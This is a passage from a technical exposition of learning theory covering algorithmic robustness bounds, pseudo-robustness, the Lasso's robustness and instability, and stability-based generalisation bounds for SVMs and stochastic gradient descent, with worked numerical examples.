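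It remains to limit Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|. This sum is twice the largest excess of training examples in any union of cells, where the excess is the union's share of the training set minus its true probability. For a single union, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, says that the excess reaches λ/2 with probability at most exp(−nλ²/2). K cells form 2ᴷ unions, so the probability that any of them has such an excess is at most 2ᴷ exp(−nλ²/2). Xu and Mannor cite this result as the Bretagnolle–Huber–Carol inequality. Setting the probability equal to δ and solving for λ gives their theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

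|expected loss − training loss| ≤ ε + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n).

The algorithm affects only ε. The second term depends on the number of cells, the number of examples and the loss limit M.

For a loss between 0 and M, the second term can be halved. The differences pᵢ − qᵢ add up to zero, so the worst case has loss M in every cell with too few training examples and zero loss in the others, which gives (M/2) Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|. The figures below use the published formula, without this halving.

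The dependence on K is harder to improve. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ| grows as √K for some distributions. However, the paper's own bound replaces K, up to a logarithmic factor, with the number of cells that contain training points.

### A classifier with an input margin

Suppose the prediction does not change within distance γ of any training input. Divide the input space into regions at most γ across, and pair each region with each of the two labels to form cells. A new example in the same cell as a training example has the same label and receives the same prediction, so its 0–1 loss is the same and ε = 0. A ball of radius γ/2 is γ across, so the number of cells, K, is twice the covering number at radius γ/2.

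The argument also holds when some training examples are misclassified. If one is, every new example in its cell is misclassified too, so the training error still reflects the error on new examples in that cell.

The table gives the second term for δ = 0.05, γ = 0.1 and inputs in a unit cube, with distance measured as the largest change in any coordinate. The last column gives the number of training examples needed to reduce the term to 0.1.

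| Input coordinates | Cells K | Second term at n = 10,000 | Examples needed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.06 | 3,400 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.17 | 28,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.53 | 278,000 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 1.67 | 2.8 million |

With two coordinates, a classifier with no training errors and a margin of 0.1 has an error rate of at most 17% on new data, with 95% confidence. With three, the bound is 53%, which is worse than guessing between two equally common classes. With four, it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. Halving the second term lowers the four-coordinate bound to 83%, but the five-coordinate bound is still 260%.

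A larger margin tightens the bound because it allows larger, and therefore fewer, cells. With four coordinates, doubling γ to 0.2 reduces K from 20,000 to 1,250 and the second term from 1.67 to 0.42. But for images with 784 pixels, even a margin of 0.5 leaves more than 10²³⁶ cells.

The theorem requires K to be fixed in advance, but K depends on the margin, which an analyst usually learns only after training. Xu and Mannor therefore share δ among all possible values of K, giving δ/(K(K + 1)) to each. This replaces ln(1/δ) in the formula with ln(K(K + 1)/δ), which increases the bound very little. In the two-coordinate example, the second term rises from 0.168 to 0.174.

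### From a Lipschitz loss to a partition

A margin makes the 0–1 loss constant within each relevant cell. For a loss that varies gradually, ε is positive, but we can make it smaller by using smaller cells. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L with respect to the input, the losses on two examples with the same label and inputs within γ of each other differ by at most Lγ. The algorithm is therefore robust with ε = Lγ for every γ, and K is again twice the covering number at radius γ/2.

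Choosing γ is now a trade-off, because smaller cells reduce ε but increase K. With L = M = 1, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the best γ gives a total bound of about 0.13 for one input coordinate, 0.26 for two, 0.39 for three and 0.49 for four. With ten coordinates, the bound exceeds 1 for every γ. Ignoring constants, the best bound shrinks as n^(−1/(d+2)) for d coordinates, so halving it takes 16 times as much data with two coordinates and about 4,100 times as much with ten.

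For an SVM, the penalty affects ε by limiting the weight norm. Suppose training minimises c‖w‖² plus the average hinge loss. This objective equals 1 when w = 0 and b = 0, so the trained classifier's value is at most 1 and its weights satisfy ‖w‖ ≤ 1/√c. Since ‖w‖ limits how fast the hinge loss can change in feature space, Xu and Mannor obtain ε = √(f(γ)/c), where f(γ) is the largest squared distance between the feature vectors of any two inputs within γ of each other. With a linear kernel, ε = γ/√c.

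For the Gaussian kernel from the previous section, with c = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, f(γ) is about 0.02 and ε is 1.41. This is more than the hinge loss of a classifier whose score is always zero, which is 1. To reduce ε to 0.1, γ must be about 0.007. Dividing a unit square into squares with that diagonal takes about 40,000 of them, or 80,000 cells with two labels, and the second term of the bound is then 3.3 times M for 10,000 examples. Raising c to 1 gives ε = 0.14 at γ = 0.1, but it also limits ‖w‖ to at most 1, which may leave a high training loss.

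The limit 1/√c holds for every training set and may be far above the trained classifier's actual norm, ‖w‖. Since ε can depend on the training set, the analyst can use ‖w‖ instead. If ‖w‖ is 2, ε at γ = 0.1 is 0.28 rather than 1.41.

### Tolerating some bad training points

Under the 0–1 loss, a single training example next to the boundary can make ε equal to 1 and the bound vacuous. Xu and Mannor deal with this by defining pseudo-robustness, which requires the cell condition for only n̂ of the n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is then at most

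(n̂/n) ε + M ((n − n̂)/n + √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n)).

The proof changes only in its first part, where each bad example may contribute up to M instead of ε. For a large-margin classifier, the bad examples are those within γ of the boundary. If the examples have two coordinates and 500 of 10,000 are that close, the gap is at most 0.05 + 0.17 = 0.22. The same proof also shows that the expected error rate is at most the fraction of training examples that are misclassified or within γ of the boundary, plus the square-root term.

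Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, argue that the main theorem is vacuous even for the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error rate. If the classes overlap, so that the same input can occur with either label, this classifier still makes mistakes. A cell that contains both right and wrong predictions gives ε = 1. They conclude that no choice of cells can avoid the problem.

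This conclusion holds for any grid that an analyst could realistically use, but not for every possible partition. If an algorithm always returned the Bayes classifier, one cell containing the points it classifies correctly and another containing the points it misclassifies would give ε = 0. But nobody knows the Bayes classifier in advance, and a learned boundary moves with the training set, while the cells must stay fixed.

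Than and colleagues replace ε with an average of separate ε values for each cell, weighted by the fraction of training examples in the cell. Under the 0–1 loss, a cell's ε is 1 if it contains both right and wrong predictions and 0 otherwise, so the average is the fraction of training examples in cells with both. Pseudo-robustness with ε = 0 adds the same fraction to the bound, so Xu and Mannor had already solved the problem for this loss. For losses that take many values, the weighted average is finer because it reflects how much the loss varies within each cell.

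Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an input x has label +1 with probability x. The Bayes classifier predicts +1 above 0.5 and is wrong a quarter of the time. If we divide this range into 25 equal intervals, only the middle one contains the boundary, and it holds about 4% of the examples. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the main theorem gives a bound above 1 on the gap, while pseudo-robustness gives about 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13.

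#### Unbounded inputs and neural estimators

Pseudo-robustness also helps when inputs can be arbitrarily large, because finitely many small cells can't cover an unbounded space. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (Rödder, Hentschel and Engelke, 2025) uses it this way for neural estimators. These are networks trained on simulated data to estimate the parameters of a statistical model when standard methods would take too long to compute. Many of these models, such as Gaussian ones, can produce values of any size.

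Rödder and colleagues draw a large box and treat every training example outside it as a bad point. Their bound on the gap therefore includes the probability of falling outside the box, multiplied by the largest possible loss. Enlarging the box lowers this probability but increases the number of cells. They prove that the gap tends to zero when the box and the permitted network weights grow slowly as the number of simulations increases. Together with two other results, this shows that the estimator's average error also tends to zero as each data set grows, provided the number of simulations and the size of the network grow fast enough with it.

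The bound has to include the probability that a point falls outside the box. In a remark on unbounded spaces, Xu and Mannor leave out a region of probability η and add η to the failure probability δ, which is not valid. Suppose η = 0.01 and a model is always right outside this region, but inside it is right only on training examples it has memorised. Its training loss is zero and its expected loss is 0.01, so the gap is 0.01 for every training set. With a million examples, K = 2 and δ = 0.05, the remark would imply that the gap is at most 0.003 with 94% probability.

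The result for neural estimators is about very large numbers of simulations. In one experiment, Rödder and colleagues used data sets of up to ten observations with five values each, so the network had up to 50 inputs. With 1,000 simulated data sets, a regularised network already came close to the lowest possible error. But splitting each of the 50 coordinates once creates about 10¹⁵ cells, so the partition bound is vacuous with 1,000 data sets. Rödder and colleagues describe their theory as conservative compared with the regularised estimators used in practice.

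### Worst-case training loss as a limit on expected loss

Xu and Mannor also draw a corollary about robust optimisation, in which a learner minimises its loss under the worst disturbance of the data. As printed, the corollary bounds every model's training loss by the average, over the training examples, of the highest loss anywhere in the example's cell, plus the usual square-root term. This bound is trivial because each example is itself a point in its cell, so the training loss never exceeds that average, even without the square-root term.

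The proof of the main theorem gives a useful version, with the expected loss in place of the training loss. The average loss in a cell is at most the highest loss in that cell, so Σ qᵢmᵢ is at most the average of the highest losses. The expected loss exceeds Σ qᵢmᵢ by at most M Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|. Writing C(s) for the cell that contains a training example s, we get, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ (1/n) Σⱼ max{loss at z : z in C(sⱼ)} + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n).

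This inequality holds without assuming that the algorithm is robust. The only randomness used in the proof is in how many examples fall in each cell, which does not depend on the model. The bound therefore holds for all models at once, including one the learner picks after seeing the data, so the learner can minimise the right-hand side directly.

The first term on the right is the worst-case training loss when an adversary may move each example anywhere within its cell. If each cell has a single label and is at most γ across, an adversary who may move every input by up to γ can raise the training loss at least as much. The worst-case training loss at radius γ plus the square-root term therefore also bounds the expected loss. This sum does not bound the robust risk at that radius, because the adversary has moved only the training examples.

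The memoriser from the first section has zero worst-case training loss and high expected loss, which does not contradict the inequality. Intervals of length 0.2 divide its input range into 50 cells, so with two training examples and δ = 0.05 the square-root term is about 6. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 7,500 examples. But with that many examples spread over the range, a classifier that answers +1 within 0.5 of any training point would almost certainly answer +1 everywhere.

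### Shifted data, quantiles and dependent samples

The same split of the gap works when new examples come from a different distribution than the training examples. If p′ᵢ is the new probability of cell i, Xu and Mannor add Σ|p′ᵢ − pᵢ| to the bound. The printed term lacks the factor M, which doesn't matter under the 0–1 loss but can make the term too small for larger losses. Suppose the loss is 0 in one cell and 10 in another, all the training data come from the first cell, and a tenth of the new data come from the second. The expected loss rises by 1, but the printed term is only 0.2. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (2024) includes the factor.

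The added term depends only on changes in the cell probabilities. Researchers often measure distribution shift by total variation, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to every possible set. If the data take finitely many values and a camera fault moves each of them by 0.01 to a value that never occurred before, total variation reaches its maximum, but the added term is zero if no input leaves its cell. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a later bound by Mansour and Schain that combines algorithmic robustness with prior knowledge of how far the training and test distributions differ.

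Xu and Mannor also extend the theorem to quantiles of the loss, which are less sensitive to a few extreme values than the average is. Let λ₀ be the square-root term without the factor M. The median test loss then lies, to within ε, between the (0.5 − λ₀) and (0.5 + λ₀) quantiles of the training loss. With two input coordinates and the margin of 0.1 used above, these are roughly the 33rd and 67th percentiles.

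In another extension, the training examples come from a Markov chain, a process in which each state depends on the previous one. The influence of the chain's starting state must fade at a guaranteed rate. From any state, there must be a probability of at least α that the chain behaves, T steps later, as if its state had been drawn afresh from a fixed distribution. The square-root term then grows by a factor of T/α, so a chain with T = 1 and α = 0.5 needs about four times as many examples to keep that term the same size.

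### Whether generalisation requires robustness

The theorems so far show that robustness is sufficient for a small gap if K is small enough. Xu and Mannor also claim that robustness is necessary, calling it "a fundamental property that is required for learning algorithms to work". Here they use a different definition, weak robustness.

Weak robustness is defined for a fixed, growing sequence of training sets, with a test set of n new examples drawn for each n. A learning method is weakly robust if there are collections Dₙ of possible test sets such that, as n grows, the probability that the test set belongs to Dₙ tends to 1 and the largest difference between the training loss and the average loss on any test set in Dₙ tends to 0. The method generalises if the difference between its expected loss and its training loss tends to 0. By the theorem, a method generalises if and only if it is weakly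 robust.

To prove that weak robustness is sufficient, Xu and Mannor write the expected loss as the expected average loss on the test set. This average is close to the training loss when the test set belongs to Dₙ. The probability that the test set falls outside Dₙ tends to zero, and the loss is at most M even then, so the expected loss must approach the training loss.

The proof that weak robustness is necessary for generalisation shows how weak the condition is. Xu and Mannor suppose that a method is not weakly robust, and collect the test sets on which its average loss is within some tolerance of its training loss. If the probability of these collections tended to 1 for every tolerance, they could serve as Dₙ with a slowly shrinking tolerance, and the method would be weakly robust. So for some tolerance, the average test loss differs from the training loss by more than that tolerance with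 a probability that does not tend to 0. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average test loss approaches the expected loss. The gap between the expected loss and the training loss therefore does not tend to 0 in probability either, so the method does not generalise.

Dₙ can thus be the collection of test sets on which the model does about as well as in training. The definition doesn't require these test sets to resemble the training set, although Xu and Mannor suggest thinking of them as perturbed copies of it. Weak robustness means only that the loss on a fresh test set approaches the training loss with high probability. By the law of large numbers, this is equivalent to the expected loss approaching the training loss, so the theorem, though correct, comes close to restating generalisation.

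Even the narrow-gap classifier from the first section is weakly robust, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a method must resist moved inputs to generalise. *Robustness and Generalization for Metric Learning* (2012) extends the equivalence to algorithms that learn a measure of distance between examples. It uses a corresponding definition and the same argument by contradiction, so the same objection applies.

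### Where the bound is loose and where its rate is optimal

When we know only a classifier's margin, the partition bound improves on earlier work. Xu and Mannor compare it with an older bound based on the fat-shattering dimension, which is the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way with a given margin. Both bounds start with the fraction of training examples that are misclassified or too close to the boundary, so they differ only in their second terms. With two coordinates, γ = 0.1, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 12 in the older bound and 0.17 in the partition bound. The older bound uses balls of radius γ/16 instead of γ/2 to cover the space, and it has extra logarithmic factors. For particular methods such as boosting and neural networks, other researchers had already removed the older bound's factor of ln n.

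The approach also covers algorithms that two standard theories, VC theory and uniform stability, cannot handle. The set of neural networks of unlimited size has infinite VC dimension, meaning that there is no limit to the number of points they can label in every possible way. The Lasso, a form of linear regression, is robust but not uniformly stable.

For SVMs and the Lasso, however, Xu and Mannor concede that their bounds are looser than earlier ones. Robustness bounds depend exponentially on the number of input coordinates, whereas bounds based on VC dimension depend on it linearly. They also note that their bounds grow with a power of the covering number, and the older ones with a power of its logarithm. For 784 pixels, a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 examples, √(K/n) is about 10³⁹⁰, while √((ln K)/n) is about 0.4. The second figure ignores constants and is not itself a guarantee.

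Xu and Mannor explain that their argument uses only the fact that the loss changes slowly, not that the boundary is flat. A few numbers determine a flat boundary, so examples in one part of the space restrict the predictions everywhere else. The partition argument treats each cell separately and so loses this information. Xu and Mannor suspected that letting the cells depend on the training set might close the gap, but their proof does not extend to that case.

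For majority voting, by contrast, the partition bound has the best possible rate. Majority voting divides the input space into k fixed cells and gives each cell the majority label of its training examples. Two examples with the same label in the same cell always have the same loss, so the algorithm is (2k, 0)-robust and the bound on its gap is of order √(k/n). Xu and Mannor cite a result that the smallest excess error any method can guarantee on this problem, measured against the best labelling of the cells, is also of order √(k/n).

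No method can do better in general because the labels in one cell carry no information about the labels in another. With 10,000 examples spread evenly over 100 cells, each cell has 100. If the true share of +1 labels in a cell is 55%, its sample contains about 55 of them, with a standard deviation of about 5. In about one in seven such cells, most of the sampled labels are −1, so the error rate there is 55% instead of 45%.

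## The Lasso: robust to moved inputs, unstable to a changed training set

The partition bound needs so many examples because it treats every cell separately. Uniform stability, described in the first section as insensitivity to a changed training example, leads to a bound that doesn't use cells.

An algorithm has uniform stability β if, for every training set of n examples, removing any one of them changes the loss at any point by at most β. For losses between 0 and M, Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

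expected loss ≤ training loss + 2β + (4nβ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The proof first bounds the average gap over all training sets. A training example and a new one come from the same distribution, so swapping them does not change any average. The average gap therefore equals the average change in the loss at a new point when that point replaces a training example. A replacement is one removal and one addition, so this change is at most 2β.

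The last term accounts for unlucky training sets. Replacing one example changes the expected loss by at most 2β and the training loss by at most 2β + M/n, so it changes the gap between them by at most 4β + M/n. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard bound on how far such a quantity strays from its average, then gives this square-root term.

### Why a squared-norm penalty makes a kernel method stable

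Suppose an SVM minimises the average hinge loss plus λ‖w‖², with no offset b. Let w be the minimiser for all n examples, and u the minimiser when we delete the loss on example i. Because of the squared penalty, each objective rises by at least λ times the squared distance from its minimiser. The full objective is therefore at least λ‖u − w‖² higher at u than at w, and the reduced objective is at least λ‖u − w‖² higher at w than at u. When we add the two inequalities, everything cancels except the loss on example i:

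2λ‖u − w‖² ≤ (loss of u on example i − loss of w on example i)/n.

If no feature vector is longer than κ, the hinge loss at any point changes by at most κ‖u − w‖. The right-hand side is then at most κ‖u − w‖/n, so ‖u − w‖ is at most κ/(2λn). The loss at any point therefore changes by at most β = κ²/(2λn).

With the Gaussian kernel, every feature vector has length 1. For n = 10,000 and λ = 0.1, β is 0.0005. As in the partition bound for SVMs, ‖w‖ is at most 1/√λ, here 3.16, so the hinge loss is at most 4.16. With δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is 0.001 + 24.16 × 0.0122, or about 0.30. With 95% confidence, the error rate on new data is at most the average training hinge loss plus 0.30.

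The number of input coordinates does not appear in this calculation, so for a fixed κ the bound is the same for 784 pixels as for one. The partition bound for 784 pixels was vacuous even with a margin of 0.5. With a linear kernel, however, κ can grow with the number of pixels. An image with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 can have a squared length of 784, which makes β 784 times as large as for a single pixel unless we rescale the inputs.

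The SVM's stability also depends on whether the penalty applies to the offset b. If it does not and all the inputs are identical, the SVM predicts the more common label. With 51 positive and 50 negative labels, it sets b = 1. Changing one positive label to negative moves b to −1, and the hinge loss on a negative example falls from 2 to 0. The same happens with any odd number of examples, so the SVM with a free offset is not uniformly stable. Including b in the penalty restores the result.

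### Sharper bounds with high probability

Lowering λ to 0.01 in the Gaussian example raises β to 0.005 and the bound to 2.6, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The average gap is still at most 0.01. Nearly all of the 2.6 comes from the term that allows for unlucky training sets, where the proof multiplies β by about √n.

Feldman and Vondrák (2019) and then Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2020) reduced this allowance. Up to constants, their bounds on the gap are

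- β ln n · ln(n/δ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/n) in the 2019 result;
- β ln n · ln(1/δ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/n) in the 2020 result.

The older proof allows every example to shift the gap in the same direction. The 2020 proof writes the gap as a sum of n terms, one per example. Each term averages to zero over its own example and depends only weakly on the other examples, so much of the variation cancels.

The table extends the example from the first section, with losses between 0 and 1, β = 1/√n and δ = 0.01. It omits constants, so only the trends are reliable.

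| Training examples | β | 2002 bound | 2019 bound | 2020 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 2.1 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

When β = 1/√n, the 2002 bound stays vacuous however much data we collect, while the newer bounds shrink almost as fast as 1/√n. For an SVM, this β corresponds to a penalty λ of order 1/√n, so λ can shrink faster with n under the newer bounds than under the 2002 bound.

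### The Lasso as insurance against noisy features

The Lasso is linear regression with a penalty on ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It tends to produce sparse solutions, in which many features have a weight of exactly zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor showed in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008) that it also protects against a particular disturbance of the training data.

Arrange the inputs in a table X with one row per example and one column per feature, and let y be the list of targets. An adversary may add a disturbance δⱼ to column j, as long as its Euclidean length is at most cⱼ. The budgets are separate, so using all of one leaves the others untouched. For every w, the largest prediction error the adversary can cause is

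max ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖ = ‖y − Xw‖ + Σ cⱼ|wⱼ|,

where Δ is the table of disturbances. With equal budgets, minimising the right-hand side is the Lasso. Software usually squares the error term, which only changes the penalty coefficient that gives the same solution.

The right-hand side is an upper limit by the triangle inequality, since disturbing column j changes the predictions by a vector of length at most cⱼ|wⱼ|. The adversary reaches this limit by moving every column parallel to the vector of current errors, in whichever direction makes the errors larger. Suppose two examples have errors of 0.3 and 0.4, a total length of 0.5, and the weights are 2 and −1. With a budget of 0.1 for each column, the adversary can raise the errors to 0.48 and 0.64, whose length is 0.8, matching the formula's 0.5 + 0.1 × 3. Like the earlier formula for kernel regression, this one holds without a separability condition.

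This budget suits errors from a sensor or preprocessing step that corrupts one feature across the whole data set. The budget must grow with the number of examples. If a sensor misreads each of 10,000 examples by 0.1, the column moves by 0.1 × √10,000 = 10.

The separate budgets also explain the sparsity. If the adversary instead has one joint budget l, so that the squared sizes of the column disturbances sum to at most l², the penalty becomes l times the Euclidean norm of w, which does not tend to produce zeros. With separate budgets, a feature gets no weight if the adversary could make it irrelevant. For example, if there is only one feature and its column has a component of 0.08 in the direction of y, a budget of 0.1 is enough to remove that component, so the Lasso gives the feature zero weight. Xu and colleagues prove that, with many features, those nearly perpendicular to both the targets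 and the relevant features get zero weight.

Xu and Mannor also give the constants for the Lasso's algorithmic robustness. Their version minimises the average squared error plus c‖w‖₁. At w = 0 this objective equals Y, the average squared target, so the trained weights satisfy ‖w‖₁ ≤ Y/c. If two examples differ by at most γ in every input and in the target, their absolute errors differ by at most (Y/c + 1)γ. The Lasso is therefore (K, ε)-robust with ε = (Y/c + 1)γ, where K is the number of balls of radius γ/2 needed to cover the space of inputs and targets.

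These constants give a weak bound. With one input between 0 and 1, targets between −0.5 and 0.5, and c = 0.1, ‖w‖₁ is at most 2.5. If γ = 0.1, there are 100 cells and ε is 0.35. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the partition theorem then limits the gap to 0.71, although a rule that always predicts zero is never wrong by more than 0.5.

### How one example can switch the selected feature

Suppose a data set contains the same feature twice. In each of its 10,000 examples, both copies equal the target, which is either 1 or −1. A Lasso that minimises the average squared error plus 0.2‖w‖₁ gives the copies a total weight of 0.9. Every division of this weight into two non-negative parts has the same error and the same penalty, so every such division is a solution.

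If the software puts all the weight on the first copy, we can add one example in which the first copy is 1, the second is 0 and the target is 0. The old solution predicts 0.9 for this example. If we move all the weight to the second copy, the prediction becomes 0 and the error on the other 10,000 examples doesn't increase. This is now the only best solution, apart from a negligible change in the total weight. Adding one example has changed the absolute error at that point by 0.9, and the change would be the same with a million other examples. Splitting the weight equally at the start doesn't help much, because the error still changes by 0.45.

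If we replace 0.2‖w‖₁ with the squared penalty 0.1‖w‖², each copy gets a weight of 0.476, and the added example changes the prediction at that point by only about 0.00025. Shifting all the weight to one copy would increase the penalty by more than fitting one example in 10,001 better could reduce the loss.

Xu and Mannor state the result for data that contain any set of features twice. On such data, the Lasso's uniform stability β is at least the worst loss that a Lasso trained on one copy of the features can have on an example with target zero. This loss does not shrink as n grows, because repeating the worst training set many times gives the same solution.

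### What the conflict between sparsity and stability covers

Xu and colleagues present the Lasso's instability as one case of a general theorem that no algorithm that encourages sparsity can be stable. The duplicated-feature argument uses little that is specific to the Lasso. It assumes that the learner minimises a loss plus a penalty, and that the penalty does not rise when all the weight moves from one copy of the feature to the other. With the added example, moving the weight lowers the sum of loss and penalty.

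Sparsity in this sense means that the algorithm can drop a redundant feature. An algorithm that merely sets many weights to zero can still be stable. The elastic net, which adds a squared penalty to the Lasso's, is an example. The derivation for the SVM still works when the objective includes another convex penalty, so for a loss with a bounded slope the elastic net has β of order 1/(λn), where λ is the coefficient of the squared term. It still gives irrelevant features a weight of zero, but it divides the weight equally between identical copies of a feature. An analyst can therefore have both stability and many zero weights by giving up the selection of a single feature from each group of duplicates.

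Uniform stability also considers every possible training set, including very unlikely ones. In the example, the copies agreed 10,000 times and then disagreed. If they disagree on 1% of examples drawn from the distribution, the chance that they agree on all 10,000 is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If they never disagree, the Lasso's choice of copy doesn't affect new predictions. The choice may still matter to someone who interprets the model, such as a doctor who wants to know which measurement predicts a disease.

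### Generalisation without uniform stability

Low uniform stability β is sufficient for a small gap but not necessary, and the Lasso shows why. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* has a bound for linear predictors with ‖w‖₁ ≤ B, inputs between −1 and 1, and a loss such as the absolute error, which changes by at most 1 for each unit of prediction. With m features, the gap is at most

2B√(2 ln(2m)/n) + M√(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

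For the Lasso with B = 2.5, M = 3, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.14 with one feature and 0.27 with 784. Duplicating all 784 features, which makes the Lasso unstable, raises it only to 0.28. The bound depends on the size of the set of predictors that the penalty allows. Every predictor in that set has a small gap, so the gap stays small even if changing one example makes the learner choose a different predictor.

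Xu and colleagues also prove, from robustness alone, that the Lasso is consistent, meaning that its expected squared error approaches the lowest that any linear predictor can achieve. They spread each training example evenly over a small box, which gives a smoothed estimate of the true distribution. The worst-case training error is at least as large as the error under this estimate, because the adversary can move each example anywhere in its box. As data accumulate and the boxes shrink, the estimate approaches the true distribution.

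Their proof assumes that the data are bounded and have a density. Like the SVM proof, it requires many more examples as the number of features grows. With m features and boxes of half-width c, n·c^(m+1) must grow without limit. With ten features and c = 0.1, n must be far above 10¹¹ before a typical box contains many examples.

### Stability of stochastic gradient descent

Networks have no single well-defined minimiser to compare before and after a change, so researchers study the training procedure instead. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeatedly picks a training example at random and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on that example. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) compared two runs that used the same random picks on training sets differing in one example. Cayci (2025) restates their starting point in *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization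 Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models*: if the two trained networks' losses at any point differ by at most ε on average over the picks, then the expected gap between training loss and loss on new data is at most ε.

Suppose the loss is convex in the weights, its slope is at most L, and the slope changes by at most s per unit of movement. If the step size α is at most 2/s, a step on a shared example never moves the two runs further apart. A step on the example that differs can add at most 2Lα to the distance, and SGD picks that example with probability 1/n. After T steps, the expected gap is at most (2L²/n) × (α₁ + … + α_T). With L = 1, n = 10,000 and α = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 after ten passes through the data and 1 after fifty, so stopping early limits the gap, as the penalty does.

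A network's loss is not convex in its weights, and a step on a shared example can then multiply the distance between the runs by 1 + sα. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, explain what follows from this. Over a whole run, the factors multiply to about exp(s × the sum of the steps). With s = 1 and the run of ten passes above, this is e¹⁰⁰⁰. To keep the growth moderate, the proof needs steps that shrink as c/t, where t counts the steps. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound of Hardt, Recht and Singer is then

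(1 + 1/(sc)) / (n − 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(sc+1)) × T^(sc/(sc+1)).

With L = c = s = 1, n = 10,000 and T = 100,000, this bound is 0.09, compared with 0.002 from the convex formula for the same steps. With s = 10 it is 4.1, which is vacuous. Few people train with such small steps. When Ma and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, steps that shrank as 1/√t gave faster training and better test accuracy than steps that shrank as 1/t.

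They prove that some step-size schedules of order 1/√t are also safe for homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by a positive number a multiplies the output by a^H for some fixed H. Rescaling the weights never changes the predicted label, so only their direction matters. For H = 3, the effective step size for the direction is the actual step size times ‖w‖. Training on their loss shrinks ‖w‖, so an actual step size of order 1/√t can give an effective one of order 1/t.

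The theorem shows that suitable schedules exist but doesn't cover every schedule of that order. It also requires noisy labels and a training loss that stays above half the lowest achievable expected loss. Its constants are large. For the paper's example loss, which lies between 1 and 2.83 when ‖w‖ = 1, the formula gives at least 8.6 with n = 10,000 and T = 100,000.

Cayci extends stability analysis to a method that rescales each step using an estimate of the loss's curvature. The result covers very wide networks whose weights stay near their starting values. One term of the bound grows as √k/m^(1/4) for k steps and m units per layer. Ignoring constants, reducing that term to 0.1 after 1,000 steps requires 10¹⁰ units per layer. More damping, which shortens the steps, improves the stability bound but worsens the bound on training error.

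### Computing stability for one training run

These formulas need constants, such as s, that nobody knows for a real network. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) replaces the formulas with a computation on the actual data set and training procedure.

The method uses Abstract Gradient Training, which tracks an interval for each weight instead of a single value. At each step, it widens the intervals enough to contain every weight that training could have reached with up to k of the n training examples replaced. Passing a test example through the network with these intervals gives a lower and an upper bound on its loss. Replacing up to k training examples can change that loss by at most the difference between the two bounds.

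A certificate describes only the observed training set, while the gap depends on the data distribution. To bound the expected gap, the method computes certificates for several values of k, multiplies each by e^(−k/√n), and takes the largest product, B. With probability at least 95% over the observed data, the expected gap is at most about 3.9 × B. With 500 examples, the multiplier is still about 0.37 at k = 22, so the bound is small only if the certificates stay small well beyond one replacement.

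The result bounds the average gap over training sets, which can be small even when the gap is large on some of them. An algorithm with a gap of 1 on 5% of training sets and 0 on the rest has an average gap of only 0.05. An appendix gives a bound for the model actually trained, but it multiplies the certified change from replacing the whole training set by about 56 when n = 500. This bound is small only if the data had almost no influence on the model.

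The certified models are all small:

- For halfmoons, a synthetic problem with two inputs, the network has 16 hidden units.
- For odd and even handwritten digits from MNIST, the network has up to 32 hidden units and takes 50 summary coordinates computed from the pixels.
- For animals and vehicles from ImageNet, a small network takes the features computed by a frozen ResNet-18.
- For hate speech on Twitter, a small network takes the text representations of frozen language models such as Gemma-4-E2B. The certificate covers only the small network.

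Except for halfmoons, the training sets have 500 examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds that are orders of magnitude tighter than other sound ones, and competitive with numerical estimates that carry no guarantee. One of those estimates repeatedly fell below the true gap on halfmoons. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker plot their bounds without listing values, but the bounds have a minimum because the formula estimates average certificates from a validation set and adds a safety term. With 1,000 validation examples, 100 values of k and 95% confidence for that step, the final bound cannot fall below about 7% of the certified range of the loss. With the 500 validation examples of the hate-speech task, the minimum is about 15%.

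The bounds also loosen as the network gets deeper or training gets longer, because the intervals keep widening. Clipping gradients, which limits how far one example can move the weights in a step, tightens the bounds. The computation takes only two to four seconds for 100 values of k and 100 training steps. The computation also remains valid at step sizes above 2/s, where the convex formula no longer applies.

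## Networks with bounded weights: when the partition bound says something

Stability bounds for networks need either unknown constants or a computation over the whole training run. The partition theorem for large-margin classifiers needs only a limit on how fast the trained network's loss changes as an example moves, and Xu and Mannor derive such a limit from the size of the weights.

### How bounded weights limit ε

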